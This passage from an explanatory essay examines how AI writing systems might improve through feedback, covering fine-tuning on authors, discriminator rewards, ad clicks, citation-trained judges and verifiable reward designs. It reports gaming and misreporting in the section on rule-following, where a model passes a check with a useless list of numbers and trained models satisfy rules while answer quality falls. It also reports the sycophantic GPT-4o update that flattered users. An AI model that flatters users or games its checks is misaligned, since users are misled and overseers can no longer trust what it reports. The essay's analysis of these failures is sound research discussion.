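|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The paper gives percentages for the fine-tuned models but mainly odds ratios for the others, which the table converts in the same way. The odds ratios make the results look more dramatic than they are. For example, the paper says experts judging writing quality had a roughly eightfold preference for human work over the first group of AI passages, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time.

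This study compares experts with general readers, which the tests of AI judges did not do. Given the same pairs, general readers slightly preferred the writing that experts strongly disliked. A developer who relied on general readers would have concluded that the AI models already wrote better than MFA writers, and might have seen little reason to fine-tune them. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality before fine-tuning was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

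Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts recognise as typical of AI. A detection program identified 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts disliked the detectable passages partly because of their clichés.

The experts' preference for the fine-tuned writing is less certain than the general readers'. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the result rests on 30 pieces of AI writing, and the margin of error on the experts' 58% runs from about 52% to 63%. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel, which could easily cost more than the computing.

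This is fairly strong evidence against the first step of the original argument, that a system needs judgements of its new attempts to improve. GPT-4o's earlier training did include such judgements, because it used reinforcement learning. But nobody judged the models' attempts during fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning was enough to change the experts' minds.

The study shows much less about original writing. The human writers had to imitate another author's voice, which most of them hadn't trained to do, and they worked from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned models had learned from all of that author's books. The instructions also specified what happened in each passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot. The passages were 450 words long, which is too short to test whether a story stays coherent.

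Every style in the experiment had taken a writer years to develop, and critics and readers had already approved it. A developer who wants a new style has no books to train on. They could fine-tune a model on two authors' books and hope for an interesting mixture, but most mixtures would presumably be bad, and somebody would have to pick out the good ones.

Models can also reproduce passages from the books they were trained on. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no copied passages in their test, but *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, cites later work in which fine-tuning on literature led models to reproduce memorised text. Readers may enjoy a copied sentence as much as an original one, so a preference test may not reveal copying.

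### Rewarding writing that looks human

Fine-tuning gives a model no feedback on its own attempts, but a discriminator, a model trained to tell human writing from machine writing, can provide some. The writing model receives a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its text as human-written.

The developer can train the discriminator on the writing model's latest work as often as they like without human labels, because they already know that a machine wrote it. An ordinary reward model would need new human comparisons.

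Suppose people write a certain kind of story with frequency *h*, and the model writes it with frequency *m*. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and machine stories, the best estimate it can make of the chance that such a story is human is

$$D = \frac{h}{h + m}$$

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model was trained using only an AI judge, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. If the model's share were exactly half, an ideal discriminator that looked only at tone would give an ominous story a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Training on those scores would make ominous stories rarer until the model wrote them as often as people do. Every story would then score 0.5, so further training on the scores would not change how often the model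 wrote ominous stories.

The reward combined an AI judge with a discriminator, a model that estimates the chance that a story was written by a human. An AI-written story earned nothing unless the judge preferred it to a human story written for the same prompt. If the judge preferred it, the reward was the discriminator's estimate. The 25,000 human stories used in training came from Reddit, where readers had given them high scores. The discriminator saw short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that saw the full text relied heavily on length.

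With this method, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5. Training with the AI judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories, and training with the discriminator alone barely raised the win rate. This suggests that the discriminator mainly kept the stories varied, while the judge made them better. But the study reports no human comparison of the stories, so the evidence that they improved comes only from another AI model's judgments.

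After ordinary fine-tuning on the same Reddit stories, the model wrote worse stories, which lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops. The success with famous authors came under different conditions. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a much stronger model and told it what should happen in each passage, whereas Damani and colleagues used a model with only eight billion parameters and had it write whole stories from short prompts.

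A discriminator seems to have worked better in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), where a single model with seven billion parameters acted as both poet and critic. The critic compared a poem by a human expert with one by the model and earned a reward for picking the expert's. The poet earned a reward when the critic picked the model's poem, and both earned a smaller reward for a tie. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poems to the experts' 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% for the original model. Again, the reported scores came from an AI model, not from people.

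The formula also shows why this kind of reward is a poor guide to originality. If the model writes a kind of story that no human in the collection wrote, *h* is zero, so the ideal discriminator gives the story a score of zero, however good it is. A model that wrote better than people would also lose reward if the improvement made its work easy to tell apart from theirs.

### Clicks on advertisements

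An audience, unlike a book, can respond to something new. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used such responses to train a model at Meta, which owns Facebook. The model suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which ones to run.

Facebook advertisers had long been testing several texts with the same picture and target audience, so any consistent difference in clicks came from the words. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of such texts, using only texts with at least 2,000 views. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the better one. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used the model for reinforcement learning.

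Audience behaviour provides a huge number of human judgements. A wider collection of 5.5 million texts, selected in much the same way, must have had at least 11 billion views. At two seconds per view, that is about 6 million hours of attention, which would cost $122 million at $20 an hour, but Meta didn't have to pay for it.

But each view provides very little information about the text. Suppose the true click-through rates of two texts are 3.1% and 3.3%. After 2,000 views each, they should have about 62 and 66 clicks, but chance can easily move either total by eight. The better text will be ahead only about 64% of the time. The 4,000 views provide about 0.06 bit of information about which text is better, less than a third of what a single judgment provides when it comes from a hired judge who is right 75% of the time.

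Noise of this kind may partly explain why the reward model picked the more popular text only about 57% of the time, but it was still accurate enough to be useful. In a ten-week trial in early 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the new model or to an older one that had learned only by imitating selected ads. The new model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers assigned to it also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, presumably because they liked its suggestions more.

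This evidence is unusually direct because the improvement was measured in real people's behaviour rather than an AI judge's marks. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from less than 1% to about 13%. The trial also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that the new one wrote better ads than people do.

Jiang and colleagues also needed some hired judges. As training continued, the reward model's score kept rising, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to overoptimisation. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model and had people compare a small number of texts. The researchers did only one round of training, using clicks from old ads. To continue the feedback loop, they would have had to show the new model's ads to Facebook users, collect the clicks and train again.

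Clicks are a reasonable measure for an advertisement, although Jiang and colleagues note that advertisers ultimately want sales. Clicks are a much worse measure for a story, because readers click before reading any of the book, and the click shows only that the title and cover worked.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Ratings seem better than clicks because people give them after reading. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one user in a thousand rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 weekly ratings.

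In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on these ratings, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval despite the testers' doubts, and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

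The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early view was that the changes did more harm together than any did alone. They had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no measurements separating these effects, but it said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

More ratings wouldn't have solved this problem, because if people tend to reward flattery, ratings from 500 million of them will show that tendency more consistently than ratings from 500. Users may have been right about what they enjoyed. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

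Readers can respond to the same story differently over time, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks a story's quality consists in how readers respond to it. A reader might stay up until three to finish a thriller, decide the next morning that it was a waste of an evening, and forget it within a month. Another might struggle through a difficult novel and think about it for years. A rating collected at the end of each chapter would favour the thriller, and a developer who wanted to train on the later response would have to wait for it.

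### Verdicts that take years

Papers take years to gather citations, because other researchers need time to read them, build on them and publish their own. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train a model. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. The model learned to predict which one from their titles and abstracts.

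The best version was right on 82.7% of test pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and required the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%. The model also chose correctly on 83.1% of pairs of papers from 2025, after the period it had trained on. On pairs of conference submissions, it picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, so it had learned something that expert reviewers also value.

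The researchers then used a smaller version as the judge while training another model to propose research ideas. The judge compared ideas in pairs, as Motwani and colleagues' judge did with stories. A panel of three AI models preferred the ideas from the larger of two models trained this way to the original model's ideas 81.5% of the time.

Papers take years to collect citations, but for old papers that time has already passed, so a judge trained on their citations can assess a new idea in seconds. A publisher could similarly train a judge on which old novels people still read after 20 years.

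The judge's verdicts can be outdated, though, and this will take time to detect. The papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so the model's success on them shows mainly that it can predict early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Social influence can also affect citations, as it does song downloads, because researchers tend to find papers through other papers that cite them.

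Nobody has tested the proposed ideas by doing the research. To judge them by the original standard, somebody would have to carry out the studies, publish them and wait for citations.

### A new novel still has to be read

These sources supply very different amounts of feedback at very different speeds.

| Source | How much there is | Wait for a verdict on new work | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
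| Published books | Every book available for training | Gives no verdict on new work | What writers, editors and readers chose to keep |
| Human-or-machine discriminator | As much as computers can produce | Seconds | Resemblance to human writing |
| Clicks on ads | 7 million pairs in Meta's training data | As long as it takes to collect enough views | Whether the text makes people click |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Ratings from some of 500 million weekly users | The time it takes to read one answer | Immediate approval |
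| Citations | 720,341 pairs in the study by Tong and colleagues | Years | Whether other researchers use the work |

Using audience behaviour removes the need for a hired judge, but a person still has to read the text or look at the picture. This adds little delay for an advertisement, which takes a few seconds. A novel that found a large audience could produce an enormous amount of feedback, but each reader's response might take longer to arrive. A hired reader working full time can finish a 90,000-word novel in six hours, while someone who reads for half an hour before bed needs twelve days. If every round of training waited for such readers, 20 rounds would take eight months and 1,300 would take about 43 years.

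A novel would also need many readers, because behaviour is a noisy signal. Suppose 50% of readers finish one novel and 55% finish another. A developer would need about 330 readers for each book to have a 90% chance of identifying the more gripping one. If readers who give up stop halfway through on average, all the readers together would spend about 3,000 hours reading. Five hired judges who are each right 75% of the time would be about as reliable after a total of 60 hours of reading.

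The developer could get an answer sooner by recording how many readers give up after the first chapter, which takes about twelve minutes to read. But a system trained on that signal would learn to write first chapters that keep people reading, not good books. It might end every first chapter with an unexplained gunshot, without any plan for how later chapters would explain it.

A reward model trained on audience behaviour could provide scores between rounds, as Meta's did. But like any reward model, it would need new responses from real readers as the novels changed.

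Companies still pay people to judge creative work. According to Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, the head of the hiring platform Contra says that leading writers, designers and video editors can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for work such as giving feedback on AI output. The magazine also describes Pickford, a start-up whose films change during a screening in response to the audience. After each screening, its staff watch a video of it and give the model their own feedback. As at Biles's concerts, the whole audience sees the same version at once, and nobody can judge the ending until the film reaches it.

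## Turning creative work into tasks that can be checked

Developers who don't want to wait for readers' judgments can change a creative task so that part of it has a right answer. For example, a program can check whether a model correctly predicted which of two stories people preferred, even though it can't check whether a story is good. The other option is to train the model on mathematics and code, where right answers already exist, and hope that its writing improves too.

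### Picking the better of two answers

The simplest change is to turn writing into a multiple-choice test. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using about 20,000 preferences from existing datasets. Each question shows a request and two answers in random order. The model reasons about which answer is better and replies A or B. It gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the preference in the dataset and 0 if it doesn't.

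The program checks only the letter. Jia and colleagues used a similar reward to train an AI judge, then used the judge to train a separate writing model. Zhang and colleagues use one model for both judging and writing, so their method works only if getting better at judging makes a model better at writing.

The reward is also easier to earn by luck than a reward in mathematics. A model that guesses at random gets half of these questions right, so bad reasoning often earns the full reward, whereas bad reasoning about a sum seldom leads to the right number.

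Training on these questions alone left the model giving very short answers, as might be expected when every correct answer is a single letter. The researchers fixed this by adding about 1,000 ordinary prompts, scored by a reward model and given a tenth of the weight. The method therefore still needs a reward model, but relies on it much less.

The table shows scores on a creative writing test graded by an AI judge. Each column is a different model, and the rows compare the new method with ordinary reward-model training on about 20,000 prompts.

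| Training | Reasoning model, 14 billion parameters | Reasoning model, 8 billion | Model that doesn't reason first, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 49.7 | 53.1 |
| Reward model | 69.5 | 52.5 | 57.7 |
| Multiple choice plus a little reward model | 75.7 | 53.5 | 57.4 |

The larger reasoning model gained a lot over ordinary training, and the other two gained little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model must already be good at reasoning to benefit. When they instead trained the larger reasoning model directly to favour the better answer in each pair, it scored only 58.3. This suggests that the model learned something from practice at judging that it didn't learn from the preferences alone, but the comparison is unfair because the directly trained version didn't get the extra 1,000 prompts.

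### Finding the odd one out

Someone still has to choose the better answer for a multiple-choice test. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with SpyRL, a training game based on the party game Who Is the Spy?

Five copies of a model play a game in which a program picks one of them as the spy and hides part of the writing prompt from it. If the prompt is about a retired astronaut who gets postcards from Mars, the spy might not see the word "Mars", and might write about postcards from the astronaut's sister. Each copy writes a story, then reads all five and votes on which one the spy wrote. Because the program chose the spy, it can check every vote.

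A player earns 1 for a correct vote. The rewards for writing depend on how many votes each story attracts:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

Here *m_s* is the number of votes against the spy, *m_j* is the number against another writer *j*, and *m̄* is the average number against the four writers who aren't the spy. The constants β and λ set the strength of each part. Suppose both are 1, three players vote against the spy, and two vote against an innocent writer. Then *m̄* is 0.5, the spy gets −2.5, that innocent writer gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The program then subtracts the usual reward for each role, so that the spy isn't punished just for having less information.

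Training alternates between voting and writing. The program trains the voters until they are right about 90% of the time, then trains the writers until at least 40% of the votes are wrong.

Only the votes, not the stories, have right answers. A story's reward depends on how other copies of the model judge it, and Wang and colleagues label these rewards "non-verifiable" in their pseudocode. The writer therefore still learns from an AI judge, but this judge keeps getting corrections, whereas Motwani and colleagues' judge stayed frozen. In a test on mathematics, the model reached 79.5% accuracy, but only 72.3% when the voters were frozen.

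Spotting missing information is also a different skill from spotting good writing. A dull story that mentions every detail of the prompt could attract fewer votes than a brilliant one that ignores half of it. The main text says that the spy loses 20% of the prompt, but the instructions in the appendix tell players that the spy received no prompt at all. If the appendix is right, the problem is worse, because a voter only has to notice which story is unrelated to the prompt.

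People did prefer the trained model's stories, though. Ten PhD students ranked stories by four models for 400 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They ranked the trained model's story above the original model's for 80% of the prompts in one set of 200 and 85% in the other. The margin of error is about five percentage points. Only one student judged each prompt, so we can't tell how much the students would have agreed.

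On both sets, the trained model's lead was smallest on consistency and larger on novelty and emotion. This is odd if the game mainly taught the model to stick to the prompt. It may be because the instructions also told the players to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery. Some of the improvement may have come from practising this human-written advice.

The game worked about as well as an AI judge with a rubric. GPT-4o chose the SpyRL stories over those from a model trained with GPT-4o as the judge 48.9% and 48.2% of the time. That judge cost about $900 to run, while SpyRL needed no outside judge. But SpyRL was trained for 100 rounds and the other model for 50, so SpyRL may be less efficient than the near-tie suggests.

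In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for writing without anyone having to label the answers. An AI model answers a writing request, then answers it again after a program has removed some of the requirements. The reward model learns to score the first answer higher. People who ranked such answers put them in almost exactly the expected order, but this shows only that people can see which answer meets more requirements.

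Training with this reward raised a seven-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score for literature and art from 53.0 to 59.0 out of 100. However, Jia and colleagues' gibberish-writing model also scored highly on that benchmark.

### Predicting an author's next chapter

What the author of a published novel wrote next can also serve as the right answer. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a real novel, and rewarded plans that made the author's actual chapter easier to predict.

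The model receives an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measures the perplexity of the author's actual next chapter with and without the plan. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about each next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

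The score is the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity:

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right)$$

A plan that lowers perplexity by at least 2% earns the full reward of 1. A reduction between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, one between 0.05% and 1% earns 0.5, and anything smaller earns nothing. For example, a plan that reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7 lowers it by 1.5% and earns 0.9. Before training, the model's plans made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict. After training, they lowered perplexity by an average of 0.6% to 1.7%, depending on the genre.

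This approach is appealing for novels because a person would have to read the first fourteen chapters to judge chapter 15 properly, whereas the program requires no human reading. Just 22 books yielded 1,004 training examples.

However, the author's chapter is only one of many good ways to continue. Suppose the author has a detective find the body in a cellar, and the model's plan has her find it in the freezer of her own restaurant. The plan may be better than the original, but it would probably make the original harder to predict and receive no reward. The reward also covers only one chapter at a time, so a plan gets no credit for setting up a surprise ten chapters later unless the author's version of the current chapter does something similar.

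Vague plans are another risk, since some would make almost any chapter easier to predict. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a later paper on the same task, the reward also depends on another chapter chosen at random. This presumably stops a model from earning points for a plan as vague as "the chapter is interesting".

To test their method, Gurung and Lapata had the frozen model write chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared the chapters. These readers preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time.

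These favorable numbers come from only 20 comparisons each. They match 13 wins out of 17 and 11 out of 17, so a few comparisons were probably ties. Only the comparison with untrained plans shows what the training added, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The reward does at least correlate weakly with what readers like, at 0.33 across 60 comparisons.

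The model also had only seven billion parameters and wrote much worse than the authors. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter.

### Rules about length and form

Some requirements of a creative task need no clever design at all. A program can count words, look for a required phrase or check that a poem has fourteen lines. The trouble is that a text can satisfy every such rule and still be dull. Suppose a prompt asks for a story of exactly 30 words in three sentences, which mentions a lighthouse and a letter, contains one question and ends with the word "home". This story meets all the requirements:

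> Tom walked to the lighthouse and found a letter. Was it for him? It was for somebody else, so he put it back, walked down the stairs and went home.

So does this one:

> The letter reached the lighthouse eleven years after he drowned. Who was she supposed to give it to? She lit the lamp anyway, in case he was still coming home.

Most readers would presumably prefer the second story, but a program that checks the rules would give both full marks. If every story in a training group passes, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about which is best.

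A model can pass an automatic check with a useless answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. Its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and it passed. Without the rule, the same model gave a proper explanation, which AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10. They rated the five-number answer 2.00.

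Rewarding rule-following encourages this behaviour. Yoon and colleagues trained five small models on requests with up to five checkable rules each. The models' average score for following rules rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but the average quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10, according to GPT-5.6 Sol. This is overoptimisation even though the checking program made no mistakes. The models did follow the rules more often, but the rules were only part of what the user wanted.

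Developers can limit the damage by also scoring the rest of the answer. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) suggests adding a reward model trained on preferences, while *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check of whether the answer serves the user's intent. Liao and colleagues' requirement checker serves a similar purpose for creative writing. Li and colleagues instead start with a learned reward for expert writing and add rewards computed by code to correct the text's surface form.

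Yoon and colleagues found a way to do this without another model. They calculate how probable each answer would be if the original model had received the request without the rules. A bare list of numbers, for example, is a very improbable reply to a request for an explanation. An answer that follows at least one rule earns a small bonus if this probability falls between those of two answers by the original model, one written with the rules (the lower limit) and one written without them (the upper limit). Answers above the upper limit earn no bonus, because rewarding probability without a limit led to repeated phrases.

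With this method, the models' rule-following score rose to 34.6 and their quality stayed at 4.6. The compromise is sensible for answering questions but has a drawback for fiction, because an unusual story is also improbable and would often miss the bonus.

### Does skill carry over from mathematics?

Human feedback would be less of a limit if a model could learn to write by training on other tasks. Amodei told Patel, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He compared this with the early history of language models. GPT-2 generalized better than GPT-1 because it learned from a broad sample of the internet, while GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

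In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained copies of one four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the reward. The table shows each copy's accuracy on mathematics problems and its win rate on a conversation test, which was judged by an AI and corrected for length.

| Training | Mathematics | Conversation |
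|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, with checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Open-ended chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics also made the model much better at conversation, though some of that improvement was probably basic, since the original model hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved conversation far more, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. In this experiment, skill carried over better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round.

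A broader range of checkable questions helped slightly, as Amodei would expect, but adding more questions didn't seem to help. A similar model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects won only 30.3% of its conversations. The quality of an answer evidently depends on more than whether its final line is correct.

For fiction, unlike conversation, there is some evidence in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues had the model trained on their game with mathematical texts write stories. GPT-4o chose its stories over the original model's only 40.9% of the time overall, and 38.5% of the time for novelty. The model that had practised summarising documents won 59.1% of the time, perhaps because organising a summary has more in common with organising a story. The mathematics model learned from votes in the game rather than from an answer checker, so its decline may be better evidence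 about training on mathematics than about checkable rewards.

The PhD students' rankings hint at a more encouraging result. They included stories from Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods in which a model sets itself problems and learns from whether it solves them. The students placed SpyRL's stories above the original model's 80% and 85% of the time, and above Absolute Zero's 74% and 72% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, readers would prefer Absolute Zero's stories to the original model's about 58% and 69% of the time, and R-Zero's to the original model's about 52% and 58% of the time. If these two versions trained only on checkable problems, as such methods usually do, that training made the stories somewhat better.

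These models are small. Amodei was talking about much larger ones that had trained on a far wider range of tasks, and their skills could carry over better. A company like Anthropic could test this directly in a few weeks by having readers compare stories from one large model before and after it trained on mathematics and code, without telling them which version wrote each story.

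## Whether a system can become better than its judges

A system that learns quickly may still stop improving once its work is as good as its judges can recognise. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives a general argument that such a limit exists. David Silver helped develop AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a system's proposal, such as a treatment plan, without seeing how it affects the patient. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover good strategies that its judges undervalue.

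AlphaZero's score came from the result of the game, so training could reward a strange-looking sacrifice that won the game twenty moves later. If a grandmaster had scored the moves by eye instead, that sacrifice would have got a low score, and training would have made AlphaZero less likely to try it again. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

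Their alternative is a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of what the system did. For example, a health assistant might learn from the user's resting heart rate. People can supply grounded rewards too. In one of their examples, someone reports whether a cake was tasty, which they consider better feedback than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

A reader who finishes a story and says that it moved them is reporting their own response, while a publisher who rejects a novel after seeing an outline is predicting what the finished book would be like. The ceiling applies most clearly to reward models and AI judges, which predict responses that nobody has had yet, and it doesn't apply to all human feedback on creative work. Hired readers are somewhere in between, since they read the whole story but may be guessing what other people would like.

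Silver and Sutton argue from examples and don't measure the limit that human judgment sets. Silver has since founded a start-up to pursue the general idea. According to Fortune (2026), he left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, having said that he wanted to "go beyond what humans know".

### Recognising work one could not make

People can judge work they couldn't do themselves. Most people who laugh at a comedian couldn't have written the act. A system that learned from their laughter could become funnier than any of them, because they only have to notice which of two jokes is better.

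On this view, human feedback still limits how good a system can get, but the limit depends on what people can recognise rather than what they can make. Suppose a reader can nearly always tell a story that deserves 50 out of 100 from one that deserves 40, but chooses at random between a 90 and a 95. The reader might write at a level of 20 and still train a system to about 90, beyond which their choices would be too random to improve it further.

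The evidence that people can recognise better art than they can make is encouraging but limited. The passers-by who trained GenJam presumably couldn't improvise jazz, and the paid workers who guided the evolution of images were probably not artists, yet both systems improved, though from a very low level.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is a better test because the judges were skilled. The MFA writers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to those of their fellow writers 58% of the time. If their verdicts are right, they recognised work slightly better than their peers had produced, although the task was imitation rather than original writing.

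The general readers in that experiment are weaker evidence that people can recognize good writing, since they slightly preferred the clichéd passages that AI models wrote without fine-tuning. They may not have noticed the clichés, in which case learning to write may also teach people to judge writing. Or they may have noticed the clichés and not minded, which a developer who wanted to please general readers would have no reason to call a mistake.

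### How much one judgement can reveal

Information theory offers a more precise argument for a limit. Suppose there are *M* equally likely targets, meaning *M* different things the judge might want, and the system has to work out which one is correct from the judge's feedback. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates missing information to errors, then leads to this bound:

$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

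The risk is the system's average loss, where 0 is a perfect result. The loss is at most *ε* when the system does what suits the target, and at least *ε* + *Δ* when it does what suits a different target. The feedback's capacity, *C*, is the most information it can carry about the target. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero.

For example, suppose readers differ in ten ways, such as whether they like happy endings and whether they can stand talking animals. If each preference is a matter of yes or no, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible tastes. The system meets a stranger, gets one yes-or-no answer, and has to write a story that suits that person exactly. A story that suits them has a loss of 0 and any other has a loss of 1, so *ε* = 0 and *Δ* = 1. Measured in bits, *C* is 1, log 2 is 1 and log 1,024 is 10. The floor is therefore

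$$(0 + 1)\left(1 - \frac{1 + 1}{10}\right) = 0.8$$

and the system must fail at least 80% of the time. In fact it would do much worse. One yes-or-no answer leaves at least 512 tastes on average, so the system would get the right one about once in 512 attempts.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the task look harder than it is, because most readers would forgive a talking animal in a story they otherwise loved. If the loss were instead the share of the ten preferences that the story got wrong, guessing would give an average loss of 50%, and one honest answer would reduce it to 45%.

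Collecting more judgements can still be useful, even though their number doesn't appear in the formula. In the proof, the system receives one piece of feedback about a randomly drawn target and then makes a decision. If the next piece of feedback concerns a new target, the system starts again from nothing, so judgements of a million strangers' tastes won't reveal what the next stranger wants.

But if the target stays the same, the information accumulates. After *m* judgements, the system can have up to *m* × *C* bits, and the floor falls as *m* grows. The table shows the floor for 1,024 tastes, first with perfectly informative answers and then with answers that are right 75% of the time, which carry about 0.19 bit each.

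| Judgements about the same target | Floor at 1 bit each | Floor at 0.19 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 |

A floor of zero means only that the bound no longer rules out perfect work. Still, ten well-chosen questions, answered honestly, would identify any of the 1,024 tastes.

Learning to write well for a large audience is closer to the fixed-target case, because the audience's taste changes slowly enough that this month's comparisons are still useful next month. The bound is more of a problem for a system that writes for a single new user.

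The calculation assumes that every taste is equally likely, but a language model trained on a great many book reviews has learned that some combinations are common and others rare. If the model could narrow the stranger's taste to one of 16 from the request alone, the floor after one answer would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If it could narrow the taste to one of four, the floor would be zero.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

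Asking many judges the same question also helps. If 101 people judge a pair of stories independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A system that learned to predict the majority would judge far better than any one of them.

However, the same arithmetic makes shared mistakes worse. If each person has only a 40% chance of picking the better story, perhaps because its style is unfamiliar, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Silver and Sutton worry about this situation because training would steer the system away from the unfamiliar style.

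Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, deals with this kind of persistent error. The paper considers a fixed target and allows any number of labels, but argues that a system trained mainly on human judgements still can't eliminate its errors. It divides the remaining error into three parts:

$$\gamma_H = \gamma_{\text{noise}} + \gamma_{\text{pref}} + \gamma_{\text{sem}}$$

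People hired to compare ghost stories can give flawed feedback in several ways. A tired reader may pick the wrong story by accident, which is noise. Preference distortion occurs when a reader who loves gore prefers the bloodier story, although the intended audience wants dread. Semantic compression is the loss of whatever the feedback can't express, as when a reader finds a story wonderful until its last page but can report only "B is better".

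With enough labels, the first part shouldn't be permanent, but the other two could be. However, the theorem assumes that human feedback lacks some information about the target. The conclusion follows almost automatically from that assumption, because a system can't learn what its data doesn't contain. Whether judgements of stories really lack something important depends on readers and can't be determined mathematically.

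Rodriguez Dominguez also argues that adding a non-human signal lowers the floor if the signal carries information about the target that the human judgements lack. If it carries all the missing information, the floor disappears. The paper's tests of this on several kinds of data are much less convincing than the abstract suggests.

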